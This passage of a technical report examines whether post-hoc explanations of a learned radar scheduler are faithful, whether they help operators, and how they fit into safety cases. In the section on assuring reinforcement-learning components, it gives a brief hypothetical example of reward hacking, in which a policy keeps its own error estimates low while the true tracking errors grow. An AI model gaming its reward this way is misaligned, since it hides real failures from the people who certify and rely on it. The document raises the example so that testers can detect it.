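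Retraining can also change which inputs an explanation ranks as most important. When two inputs carry the same information, one training run may produce a network that relies on the first, and another run a network that relies on the second. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such inputs can match each network's own importance scores, stay the same after retraining and order every pair all at once. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had unstable rankings, although much of their evidence comes from decision trees and may not carry over to a radar network. They suggest averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. But an accident investigator needs to know about the particular network that was in the radar, and the average only describes what the training procedure tends to produce.

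### Methods that disagree and measures that disagree

Different explanation methods often give different explanations of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met such disagreements. They then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. For a neural network with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes gave negatively correlated rankings of the inputs, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. They also asked practitioners to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86 per cent of the responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

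Disagreement between explanation methods does not prove that any particular one is wrong, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. A good test score does not always show which method to believe, either. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tests explanations of learned vehicle-routing policies by altering the single stop that an explanation ranked highest. This changed the policy's choice in about half of all steps. Three explanation methods scored within 0.02 of each other on this test but highlighted different kinds of input.

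Measures of faithfulness can also conflict. In a hypothetical case, a radar network adds 0.6 seconds to a look if the target's distance or its tracking cost is high, and another 0.4 seconds if the penalty weight is low. All three conditions hold, so it adds one second. One explanation attributes the added time to the distance, and another attributes it to the penalty weight. The distance explanation scores higher on a measure of how much time each factor would add on its own, since distance would add 0.6 seconds and the penalty weight 0.4. The penalty-weight explanation scores higher on a measure of how much the added time would fall if the factor were removed, because the high tracking cost would still add the 0.6 seconds if the distance were not high.

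- A common measure keeps only the named input and hides the rest. Distance alone preserves 0.6 seconds and the penalty weight alone preserves 0.4, so the first explanation wins.
- Another measure hides the named input and keeps the rest. Hiding the distance changes nothing, because the high tracking cost still adds 0.6 seconds. Hiding the penalty weight removes 0.4 seconds, so the rival wins.

Shanklin and colleagues proved that these two measures and a third, which compares predicted with actual changes in output, can each reverse the others' rankings. They conclude that anyone choosing a measure has to justify it by what the explanation claims and how it will be used. Suppliers can also produce explanations that mislead an auditor, so it is safer to choose the measure before anyone sees the results.

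### Changing the world instead of reading the map

Some of the clearest tests have used learned policies that play video games. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 11 papers that made a total of 46 claims about such policies based on heatmaps. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of this kind. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A heatmap highlighted a gap in the bricks, which seemed to confirm a popular belief that the policy had learned to aim at gaps. But when the researchers shifted the whole pattern of bricks sideways, the highlighting did not reliably move with the gap. In Amidar, a maze game, the heatmaps often highlighted the displayed score. Different changes to that number made the policy play worse to different degrees, but the heatmaps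 stayed much the same. They recommend using heatmaps to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by changing the game. A radar engineer has an easier job because the network's sixteen inputs have names, so the engineer doesn't have to guess what a patch of pixels represents.

A weaker check replaces the trained weights with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) made this kind of test well known. If a method gives much the same explanation for a trained network and a random one, it cannot be describing anything the network learned. The explanations of the route-planning policies passed a version of this test. Altering the highest-ranked stop changed a trained policy's choice at least 1.7 times as often as it changed a random policy's. But an unfaithful explanation can also pass. The misleading surrogate for the distance policy would pass easily,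 since a random policy would produce different coefficients.

### Guarantees and narrower claims

Some defenders of post-hoc explanation reply that these criticisms apply to approximate explanations, and that engineers can now prove certain explanations correct. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes a way to find a set of inputs that is provably sufficient for a network's prediction, meaning that no permitted change to the other inputs can alter the prediction. Dwell times vary continuously, so a radar version would need a tolerance. For example, an engineer might prove that while Target 3's coordinates and tracking cost keep their present values, its dwell time stays within 0.1 seconds of its present value, however the other inputs vary within stated ranges.

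Such proofs require a lot of computation. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that the underlying problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, and that exact methods work only on small and medium-sized ones. The radar's network has 37,893 parameters, which makes it small enough to be a reasonable candidate for these methods.

A proof that a feature is sufficient to determine the policy's decision still depends on which changes the engineer permits. In the invented policy, distance (d) is sufficient to determine the dwell time. But if tracking cost (c) equals 2d in every permitted state, a program could prove that cost is sufficient too, even though the policy doesn't use it. The proof rules out cost as the reason only if the permitted changes let cost and distance vary separately.

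Computing Shapley values more accurately has a similar limit. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) calculates provable upper and lower bounds on a neural network's exact values. This removes the approximation error, but Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem also applies to exact values. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) uses no surrogate and instead searches for the connected region of states in which a policy keeps the same action, and for the smallest changes that would change that action. The method works on discrete states, so a radar team would have to round positions and costs first.

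Another reply to the problem of impossible states is to prepare the network for them in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it predicts, within a tolerance, the effects of specified changes that training prepared the model for. Radar engineers could meet the training condition by adding interference at random places and times to the training scenarios. A nearby target would then sometimes have a high tracking cost, and the network would learn how to respond to that combination.

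Defenders of after-the-fact explanations can also make a weaker claim, such as that raising Target 3's tracking cost by 1,000 square metres, with the other inputs fixed, would have lengthened the radar's look by about 0.1 seconds. Anyone with a copy of the network can check that prediction, whereas it is hard to establish that the radar looked longer at Target 3 because of its tracking cost.

### A test for a radar developer

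A developer could test DL-LIME on the five-target radar with the existing simulator:

1. Turn the explanation into predictions like the one above, and set a tolerance, say 0.05 seconds, before running anything.
2. Try the method on policies with known rules. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses handcrafted models for this purpose, because the correct answers are then certain. Here, one handwritten scheduler would use only distance and another only tracking cost. If the method gives the same explanation for both, it cannot settle whether the real network relies on cost, and the developer should change the sampling.
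3. Draw 300 states from separate simulator runs, so that they are independent, and explain the real network's decision in each one.
4. In each state, raise one target's tracking cost by itself and run the network again. Where possible, use a change that can really happen, such as interference that starts while the target's estimated position stays the same. Then compare targets at different distances that have equal costs.
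5. Count the predictions that miss the tolerance. Do the same for a crude rival that predicts the average effect every time, because an explanation that does no better adds nothing about the particular decision.
6. Repeat the test whenever engineers retrain the network.

At 1.70 seconds each, the 300 explanations would take less than nine minutes. If every prediction about tracking cost fell within the tolerance, the developer could say with 95 per cent confidence that such predictions fail in at most about 1 per cent of similar states. The surrogate for the invented distance policy would fail as soon as jamming raised a target's tracking cost, as it did when it predicted 2.2 seconds and the policy gave one second.

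The developer could also skip the surrogate and report the measured changes, as Bilodeau and colleagues suggest for sufficiently precise questions. For a model with ten inputs whose output cannot change too steeply, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would usually be enough to tell whether a 5 per cent change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1 per cent. Those runs would take 38 seconds at 1.9 milliseconds each, the speed of Lu and colleagues' 2026 network. However, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the developer would still need a way to choose which inputs to test for a radar with 100 targets and 301 inputs.

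## Whether explanations improve operators' decisions

Even a faithful explanation may not help an operator decide when to override the radar. It could do harm if the true reason for a bad allocation sounds convincing enough that the operator accepts it. Experiments on people can settle the question, but nobody seems to have published one in which radar, sonar or air-defence crews supervise a learned scheduler. The study with the most relevant users is Bung Tidblom and Jansson's design study, which developed ideas with airborne radar operators, such as a tool for recognising formations, but did not compare decisions with and without explanations. In the most similar controlled experiments, people managed several uncrewed vehicles with an imperfect software adviser.

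### Choosing a vehicle with an imperfect adviser

In an influential early study, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested three levels of transparency, meaning how much the display reveals about an agent's reasoning. Participants worked through eight missions at each level, and the agent recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. The agent was wrong on three of the eight missions at each level. With more transparency, participants used its advice more accurately and trusted it more, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload.

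Researchers at the University of Western Australia, advised by Australian defence scientists, have since run a series of similar experiments. In each mission, participants see a map with two vehicles and a search area. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and the scores are weighted for that mission, for example at 80, 10 and 10 per cent. Symbols along the routes, for rain or traffic, change the scores. The adviser recommends one vehicle, and the participant accepts the recommendation or picks the other vehicle.

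The sparse display shows only how the adviser weighted the three scores. The full display adds bar charts of its calculation, including every symbol it used. If the adviser omits some rain, the rain symbol appears on the map but not in the charts, so a participant who compares the two can catch the mistake.

### More good advice accepted, no more bad advice caught

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds for each and an adviser that was right 75 per cent of the time. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues ran two more experiments with an adviser that was right 80 per cent of the time, then pooled the results of six experiments. The table compares the full display with the sparse one. The numbers in brackets are effect sizes, calculated by dividing the difference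 by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Participants | Accepting correct advice | Rejecting wrong advice | Speed | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 of the 131 students in 2024 (the rest also saw confidence ratings) | Better (0.70) | No change | Faster (0.42) | Lower (0.16) | Higher (0.34) |
| 73 students in 2025 | Better (0.43) | No change | No change | Not compared | Not compared |
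| 88 students in 2025 | Better (0.46) | No change | Faster (0.27) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Six experiments pooled | Better | No change | Faster | Lower | Higher |

The full display made students more likely to agree with the adviser, whether or not it was right. In the first 2025 experiment, they accepted 92 per cent of the correct advice with the full display and 88 per cent with the sparse one. Since the adviser was right on 80 missions in every 100, students with the full display overruled correct advice on about three fewer missions per 100. If the adviser had been right on only 40, the same improvement would have made a difference on fewer than two. A radar crew facing a new kind of jamming could have an adviser whose accuracy is closer to 40 per cent.

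Each student in the 2025 experiments saw only about ten pieces of wrong advice per display, so the experiments could have missed a small improvement in catching errors. But each student in the 2024 experiment saw 25 per display, and neither that experiment nor the pooled analysis found an improvement.

Other researchers have had both better and worse results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes a study in which people became better at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found a large average benefit to accuracy, a medium one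 to speed, and greater dependence on the automation.

The adviser's reliability may explain part of this disagreement. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an earlier Australian experiment, extra information helped people reject wrong advice when the adviser was often wrong, but not when it was usually right. People probably check less when they rarely find errors. A navy is unlikely to field a scheduler that is wrong a quarter of the time, so its crews would be working under the conditions where explanations helped people least in catching errors.

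### Explanations on request, confidence ratings and leaving out the advice

Some designers show an explanation only on request, hoping that people will examine it more carefully if they have asked for it. Tatasciore and colleagues let students choose whether to see the full display for each mission. Students chose it on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, although it appeared at once and carried no penalty. About a fifth never chose it. The option did not improve accuracy over either fixed display, so a "why?" button on a radar console might be cheap to add but get little use.

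Another approach is to leave out the recommendation and show only the information behind it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. The students chose the right vehicle on 85 per cent of missions without recommendations and 89 per cent with them, although the recommendations were right only 82.5 per cent of the time. Extra information raised accuracy significantly only when a recommendation came with it, though the difference between the two cases was not itself significant. Without recommendations, students were slightly better at noticing errors in the displayed information (94 per cent against 93), but this gain was very small compared with the loss of accuracy.

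In the 2024 experiment, some students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" confident (90 per cent) or "somewhat" confident (60 per cent). When the adviser was less confident, the students rejected more wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice and took longer. Overall, the confidence ratings did not affect accuracy. This is unsurprising, because advice that is right 60 per cent of the time is still worth following unless a person's own judgement is better.

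McGuirl and Sarter had more success in 2006 with pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Their system's advice was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence rating was high and only 25 per cent when it was low, so pilots gained by distrusting low-confidence advice. A similar rating could help a radar crew if it separated good allocations from bad ones this sharply. Lu and colleagues' network gives no such rating, so engineers would have to build and test one before a crew could use it.

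### Studies of learned agents and working professionals

The vehicle adviser follows fixed rules rather than a learned policy. In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) tested explanations of an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and repeatedly chose which of four areas to attack. The researchers divided 124 people into four groups. One saw heatmaps of what the agent attended to, another saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each choice, a third saw both, and the last saw neither. Participants tried to predict 14 of the agent's decisions and then described how the agent worked.

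Only the group with both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the group with none. The reward bars helped people predict the agent's decisions more than the heatmaps did. But in every group, success varied widely between decisions, and no group clearly improved with practice. This is discouraging for a radar crew, which would have to anticipate five dwell times instead of one choice out of four.

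The same team had better results when people reviewed an agent's decisions afterwards. They adapted the US Army's after-action review, in which a facilitator takes people through what should have happened, what did happen and why. Participants predicted the agent's action before they saw it or any explanation. Those who followed the procedure found significantly more of the agent's reasoning flaws, and raised fewer false alarms, than people who had the same explanations without it. Because both groups had the explanations, the gain came from the structured review, and the comparison does not measure how much the explanations contributed. The result still favours having radar crews study explanations after a mission, when they have time to follow such a procedure.

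Dodge and colleagues' work was part of a large programme on explainable AI run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Turek's DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, summarise user studies with 12,700 participants, including 1,900 supervised by researchers. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need them. Turek also states that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, especially in unusual cases. This conflicts with the Australian results, but the slides give no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how strong the conclusion is.

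In one of the programme's studies, radiologists saw examples chosen to teach them how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. Afterwards, they could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the patient's actual condition. A radar operator could similarly learn to predict the scheduler's choices without being able to tell which were mistakes.

Explanations have also helped professionals in visual inspection. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* describes randomised experiments in which factory workers looked for faulty electronic products and radiologists looked for lung lesions. Both groups did better when a heatmap accompanied the AI's score. The heatmap left the score unchanged but showed people where to look, and they could recognise a defect or lesion themselves.

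The broadest evidence on current AI aids is a meta-analysis of 420 papers on people working with generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI outperformed people alone, with an effect size of 0.53, and this gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35.

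Over-reliance could also produce that last result, which seems to favor explanations. The gain over people working alone was largest when the AI was better at the task than they were. In those cases, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their average score, even if they catch none of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues also describe the comparison as exploratory, because studies that provide explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

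### When checking is worth the effort

These results fit a simple account of how people use explanations. A person given advice can accept it, work out the answer from scratch, or use the explanation to check it. Checking makes sense if it takes less effort than starting again and exposes a good share of the errors. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* similarly argues that the benefit depends largely on whether people can verify the output. If they can't, an explanation can raise their confidence without making their judgements more accurate.

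Reading a short explanation can be a slower way to catch wrong advice than working out the answer oneself. In an invented example, one piece of advice in ten is wrong. Working out the answer takes 30 seconds and always reveals an error, so catching each error takes 300 seconds on average. Reading an explanation takes ten seconds. If explanations expose half of the errors, catching one takes 20 explanations, or 200 seconds. If they expose only a fifth, it takes 50 explanations, or 500 seconds.

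Checking is easy in the vehicle task because a student can see that the rain on the map is missing from the chart. Explanations can also direct people's attention to useful evidence in a text. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments, one in which people judged whether texts were deceptive and one in which they judged whether reviews were positive. It estimates that most of an explanation's potential value comes from helping people use information in the text itself. This could raise accuracy by roughly 10 per cent in one task and 15 per cent in the other, compared with seeing only the AI's answer.

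### What a radar operator could check

A radar operator usually doesn't know the right allocation and can't work it out in 2.5 seconds. Suppose the display shows that Target 3 got a 0.95-second look because its position was uncertain. The operator can confirm that the position was uncertain, but not that 0.95 seconds was a better choice than 0.6. The reason would still be true if the network were giving Target 3 far too much time. Such an explanation takes little effort to read, but it exposes few errors and would probably make the operator more inclined to agree.

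An explanation could expose an error when the crew has information that the network lacks. Lu and colleagues' network receives no data on targets' identity, so it may spend a long time on an airliner that the crew has already identified. An operator who learns that this target is taking time from search can drop it. But a display of dwell times would be enough to show this, and instructors can teach crews before a mission that the network doesn't use identity. An explanation is most useful when the cause varies and the crew's response depends on it, as when a track takes up time because of interference rather than distance. Even then, a direct measurement of the noise around the target might be easier to check than an explanation of the network's decision.

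The charts in the Australian experiments showed the adviser's real calculation, including its mistakes. An explanation from a surrogate model can identify the wrong input, so an operator who checks it carefully may still reach the wrong conclusion. Such explanations would probably help operators less than the charts did in the vehicle task.

### Students, practice and slow tasks

Most participants in the Australian experiments were about 20 years old, had less than an hour of training, and were still improving when the experiments ended. In the second 2025 experiment, the full display made no difference to how well students told good advice from bad in the first 50 missions, but it helped in the last 50, with an effect size of 0.60. Experienced operators might therefore benefit more from explanations than these students did. But students also improved with practice whichever display they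 had, so experience alone may provide some of the benefit of explanations.

The students learned after every mission whether they and the adviser had been right. A radar crew seldom gets such feedback, since it may never find out about an aircraft that the radar missed. Researchers have done little work on how people learn from this feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) lists ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task, and several of those offered no explanations.

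The students also worked at a slower pace, with 25 to 60 seconds for each decision, enough time for a radar to make 10 to 24 allocations. They had no other duties, whereas a radar operator also talks to other units and watches for new contacts. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier work in which transparency did not offset the harm done by high time pressure or a second task.

These differences make it unsafe to apply the effect sizes to a radar. The tendency to agree too readily is more likely to carry over than the benefits, because a radar crew has less time to check the advice, uses a more reliable system and has less idea of the right answer. The increase in accepted advice could still be useful if operators interfere with a scheduler that is working well, because it would mean fewer needless overrides.

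### A trial that would decide the matter

A trial to settle whether explanations help would need qualified operators, a realistic simulator and a learned scheduler that sometimes fails. All operators would see the same status display, with search time and the age of each track. Half would first spend a day on replays of hard cases, learning where this scheduler goes wrong, while the other half would spend the day on ordinary practice. Each operator would then work some sessions with explanations of the scheduler's decisions and some without, in random order. The most informative comparison would be between operators who have explanations but only ordinary practice and operators who have training on hard cases but no explanations.

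The researchers need to know when an operator should intervene. They can use a simulator to work this out, even if nobody knows the perfect dwell times. At the start of each episode, they can copy the situation and simulate the next two minutes many times, both with no intervention and with each control the operator has, such as dropping a target or doubling the search time. If an intervention clearly leads to earlier detections or fewer lost tracks, the operator should use it; otherwise, the operator should leave the radar alone.

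The main results would be the share of faulty episodes in which the operator makes a helpful change and the share of sound episodes in which the operator leaves the scheduler alone. Researchers must report both, because someone who always intervenes will catch many faults but also disrupt a radar that is working properly. They should also record the time taken, workload and performance on a second task such as answering radio calls. Higher trust should not count as a success unless decisions also improve.

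Faults must be rare enough for operators to become complacent. If one episode in 20 is faulty, showing each operator ten faults with reasons and ten without would take 400 two-minute episodes, or more than 13 hours, spread over several sessions. In a few episodes, the display should give a plausible reason taken from a different moment. If operators follow these false reasons as readily as true ones, the reasons are persuading them without helping them judge whether the system is right.

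Tatasciore and colleagues calculated that 73 participants would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 when each person uses both displays. The training comparison puts different people in each group, so it needs more participants. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.5, the trial would need about 64 operators in each training group, or 128 in all. One navy might struggle to spare that many, but allied forces that use similar radars could share the work.

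A final session could replace the network with one trained for different waters but keep the same display. Operators would know about the change but have no time to practise. This would test Wood's warning that familiar explanations create misplaced confidence. Operators who had relied on explanations might be slower to notice the new network's faults than those who had trained on hard cases. If so, explanations would be a poor substitute for that training, even if they had helped with the first network.

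## What explanations can contribute to certification

Post-hoc explanations might be more useful as certification evidence than on an operator's display. An assessor advising an authority on whether to accept a radar can study an explanation for weeks and ask engineers to check it, while an operator would have to read it in seconds. How strong the evidence is depends on the claim the supplier uses it to support.

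### How a safety case fits together

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the radar never neglects a track for too long". Engineers divide it into smaller claims until a piece of evidence can support each one directly. The argument has to show why the original claim is true if the smaller ones are. According to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), early research on safety cases drew on theories of argumentation such as the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's.

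A safety case therefore needs an argument as well as test reports. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim about use at sea only if the trials resembled use at sea, and the supplier has to argue that they did. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) warns that a case can overestimate safety if it ignores the quality of the test data or the chance that people will use the system outside its intended scope. Reviewers also look for reasons to doubt an argument or its evidence, which *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls "argument defeaters".

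*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics say they can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. Explanations could add to that false assurance. In the vehicle experiments, seeing an adviser's reasoning made people more willing to agree with it but did not help them catch mistakes, and assessors may react similarly.

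### AMLAS and its extension to reinforcement learning

AMLAS applies this method to a machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, each of which produces part of the argument. For a radar scheduler, they would look like this:

1. **Scope.** Engineers decide which of the radar's safety requirements the network has to meet. If a conventional monitor enforces a limit, the network carries less of the burden.
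2. **Requirements.** They translate those requirements into quantities that they can measure, such as seconds of dwell time.
3. **Data.** They specify and collect the data for training and testing.
4. **Learning.** They train several networks, choose one, and log the reasons for their choices.
5. **Verification.** Independent testers try the network on data that the developers have never seen.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the network in the radar, test the two together, and record errors.

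AMLAS (Hawkins et al.) makes performance and robustness requirements compulsory, but not explanation requirements. It calls interpretability a "soft constraint", which a team may treat as a safety requirement only if the team clearly links it to a safety outcome. Every safety requirement needs at least one verification activity, so a team that includes explainability has to work out how to test it.

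The method was designed mainly for networks that learn from fixed datasets. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error. The adapted version replaces the datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan, and a verification plan that the developers don't see. Developers must log the reward function, and testers look for reward hacking, where a policy earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour. For example, if the reward uses the radar's own estimates of its tracking errors, a policy might keep those estimates low while the true errors grow.

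Their worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle trained with the same type of algorithm that Lu and colleagues used for their radar. The columns show results from the developers' own trials, the independent team's random trials, and a further set in which the vehicle started close to an obstacle.

| Requirement | 1,000 developers' trials | 500 independent trials | 250 trials near an obstacle |
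|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Collide in no more than 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements in random trials but only one in targeted trials, so Imrie and colleagues advise the team to revise its plans. The targeted trials revealed this problem without any explanation of the network.

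An assessor should object to the random trials too. The second requirement limits the time on every mission, but the results are averages, and an average of 15.5 could include many missions above 20. A radar supplier could make the same mistake by reporting the average gap between looks at a track when the claim concerns the longest gap. The assessor should also object that a success rate of 60.2 per cent in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 57 per cent.

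### Reasons for wanting explanations

The University of York's guidance *Explainability* lists four reasons for wanting explanations. An assessor or regulator may want a decision justified. Developers may want to correct errors during training, improve performance, or discover what strongly influences the learning. The developers' reasons concern an assessor only indirectly, in that developers can then show the assessor a better network. In York's guidance on *Interpretability requirements*, Ward adds that needs differ between projects. One may have a legal duty to explain accidents, while another cannot tolerate an accident and needs a model whose behaviour people can predict.

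*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of the Pentagon's chief AI office, the research organisation MITRE and a Johns Hopkins laboratory, proposes a similar method for US defence. It starts from the same claim for every system, that the system will do its job within its defined scope, without unacceptable risk, throughout its life. A team prepares by breaking this claim down and planning the evidence, then establishes assurance through repeated assessment and improvement, and maintains it once the system is in use. The framework counts damage to the mission as harm, so a late detection belongs in the assurance case even if nobody classes it as a safety failure.

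Kapusta and colleagues treat explainability as one possible way to control some risks, and warn that failures are harder to diagnose without it. A radar team following their framework would first identify a risk, such as crews overriding good allocations, and then show that explanations reduce it. Each programme decides what level of risk is acceptable, so the framework does not specify how much an explanation should count towards certification.

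### A safety case for one claim

Suppose the supplier of the five-target radar claims that no confirmed track within 20 km goes unobserved for longer than three cycles, or 7.5 seconds. A look counts as an observation if it lasts at least 0.2 seconds. The scope is at most five tracks. The radar has the runtime monitor described earlier, set to three cycles. A fragment of the safety case might look like this:

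| Smaller claim | Main evidence | What explanations add |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor orders every look in time, whatever the network proposes | Arithmetic proof, code review, tests | Nothing |
| The antenna carries out the order | Hardware tests, logs | Nothing |
| The target is inside the beam during the look | Error calculations, simulation, flight trials | Nothing |
| The monitor seldom has to step in | Simulation, 3,000 trials, a count of overrides | A reason to expect the same in similar conditions |

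Checking the third smaller claim reveals a fault in the three-cycle limit: the radar could make every look on schedule and still often point its beam away from the target. The limit was calculated for a target at 10 km. At 5 km, a beam one degree wide covers only 44 metres either side of its centre, while the error in the predicted position is still about 74 metres along each axis. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the target will be outside the beam 24 per cent of the time at 10 km and 55 per cent of the time at 5 km.

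Looking at nearby targets in every cycle would mostly solve this problem. A target at 5 km would then be outside the beam less than 0.1 per cent of the time, and the radar has enough tracking time to look at all five targets every cycle. Engineers can find and correct this mistake without knowing anything about the network.

The explanations support the fourth smaller claim. Suppose they show that the network points the radar at a target for longer when the target's tracking cost rises. A neglected track's cost rises every cycle, so the network should return to it without the monitor's help. The team has tested 300 of these explanations as described earlier, and every prediction was right.

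If an assessor removes the explanations, the main claim and the first three smaller claims keep all their evidence. The fourth smaller claim loses a reason to expect that the pattern in the trials will continue in slightly different conditions. This loss matters for performance but doesn't affect the guarantee.

Removing the monitor instead would do far more damage. The trials would show only that overly long gaps are rare in scenarios like those tested, and the explanations could not replace the lost guarantee. Suppose four targets enter heavy interference and their tracking costs rise sharply. The network might give them nearly all its tracking time for several cycles. Each explanation would correctly attribute the fifth target's short look to the other targets' higher costs, even though the claim would be false.

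### What each use can support

Explanations have been most useful for finding faults during development. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a model that helps doctors take patients off ventilators, where explanations exposed a fault in the training data. The paper includes explanations in a partial safety argument, but concludes that such methods are "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety". Once engineers have corrected a fault, the new test result is the main evidence, and the explanation serves as a record of how they found it.

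Explanations can also help engineers decide what a monitor should forbid. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Explainability for Vulnerability Identification in AI systems* (2022) sought research on using explanation methods to find the inputs that make vision networks fail, so that engineers could build rule-based limits around them. It required controls and null hypotheses. For a radar, a team could pick 100 states that explanations marked as risky and 100 at random, then start a simulation from each. If 12 of the marked states and only 2 of the random ones led to a lost track, that would justify using the explanations to search for faults.

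An explanation may help engineers check whether their requirements are complete by revealing a dependence that nobody considered. For example, it might show that the network cuts all its looks short when the penalty weight is high. The team could then add a requirement for what happens after a long period of heavy tracking. But explanations cannot show that the requirements are complete, because they would never reveal that the network needs an input it lacks, such as a target's velocity.

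Requirements can also be wrong in ways that only careful reading reveals. As printed, Imrie and colleagues' formal check of their vehicle swaps the codes for a collision and for reaching the goal, so it requires a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions. Their results show that the error is in the paper, not the software, but an explanation of the network would not have exposed it.

In an investigation, explanations support a different claim, that people can find out why the radar missed an aircraft. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) separates this backward-looking use from predicting and preventing future harm. Investigators have only a few decisions to examine, so they can check each one thoroughly. For a one-minute incident, they could change each of the sixteen inputs in each of the 24 cycles and run the network again.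 These 384 runs would take less than a second at 1.9 milliseconds each. With a network this small, investigators have little reason to rely on a surrogate, but they would still need a simulator to work out what would have happened next.

Explanations are weakest as direct proof of safety. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) acknowledges that a precise and correct explanation would let an authority assess a system with a proper understanding of its design, but adds that nobody can guarantee such an explanation and that concrete methods for showing that one is correct were still lacking. The tests described earlier partly fill that gap, but an explanation of one allocation provides no evidence about the millions that nobody explained. A mathematical proof covering every state in a specified range would be direct evidence, and an assessor could treat it as formal verification.

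A designer can also expose part of the system's reasoning. Ward and Habli discuss a DeepMind system in which one neural network turns an eye scan into a map of the tissues and a second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis. Doctors can compare the map with the scan, even though they can't follow the internal workings of either network. In a radar, a network could set a target accuracy for each track, and an ordinary formula could convert those targets into dwell times. An assessor could review the formula like any other software. The choice of targets would still need testing, but people could see and question it.

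### Writing a requirement that somebody can test

A tester cannot check the requirement "The scheduler shall be explainable" because it doesn't specify anything to measure. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that helps a member of a particular group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. A requirement has to specify the group, what its members need to understand, the context and the goal. In their pattern for safety cases, Ward and Habli similarly ask whether the right people receive the right kind of explanation, at the right time and place and in a suitable format.

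The table gives two possible requirements for the radar, one for each audience. The thresholds are invented, and a real team would have to justify its own.

| | Operator | Accident investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which tracks are keeping search below 12 per cent? | Which single change would have given the neglected track a look? |
| Time limit | A message of at most 15 words, within 5 seconds | An answer within ten minutes of opening the log |
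| Minimum fidelity | Dwell times from the surrogate are within 0.05 seconds of the network's in 95 per cent of cases | Exact, because the tool runs the network itself |
| Test of the reason | Setting the named tracks' uncertainty to average restores search to 12 per cent in 95 per cent of cases | A separate copy of the network gives the same result every time |
| Effect on the decision | Helpful changes rise by at least 10 percentage points in faulty episodes, and needless ones by no more than 2 in sound episodes | Investigators find the planted cause in nine out of ten rehearsed incidents |

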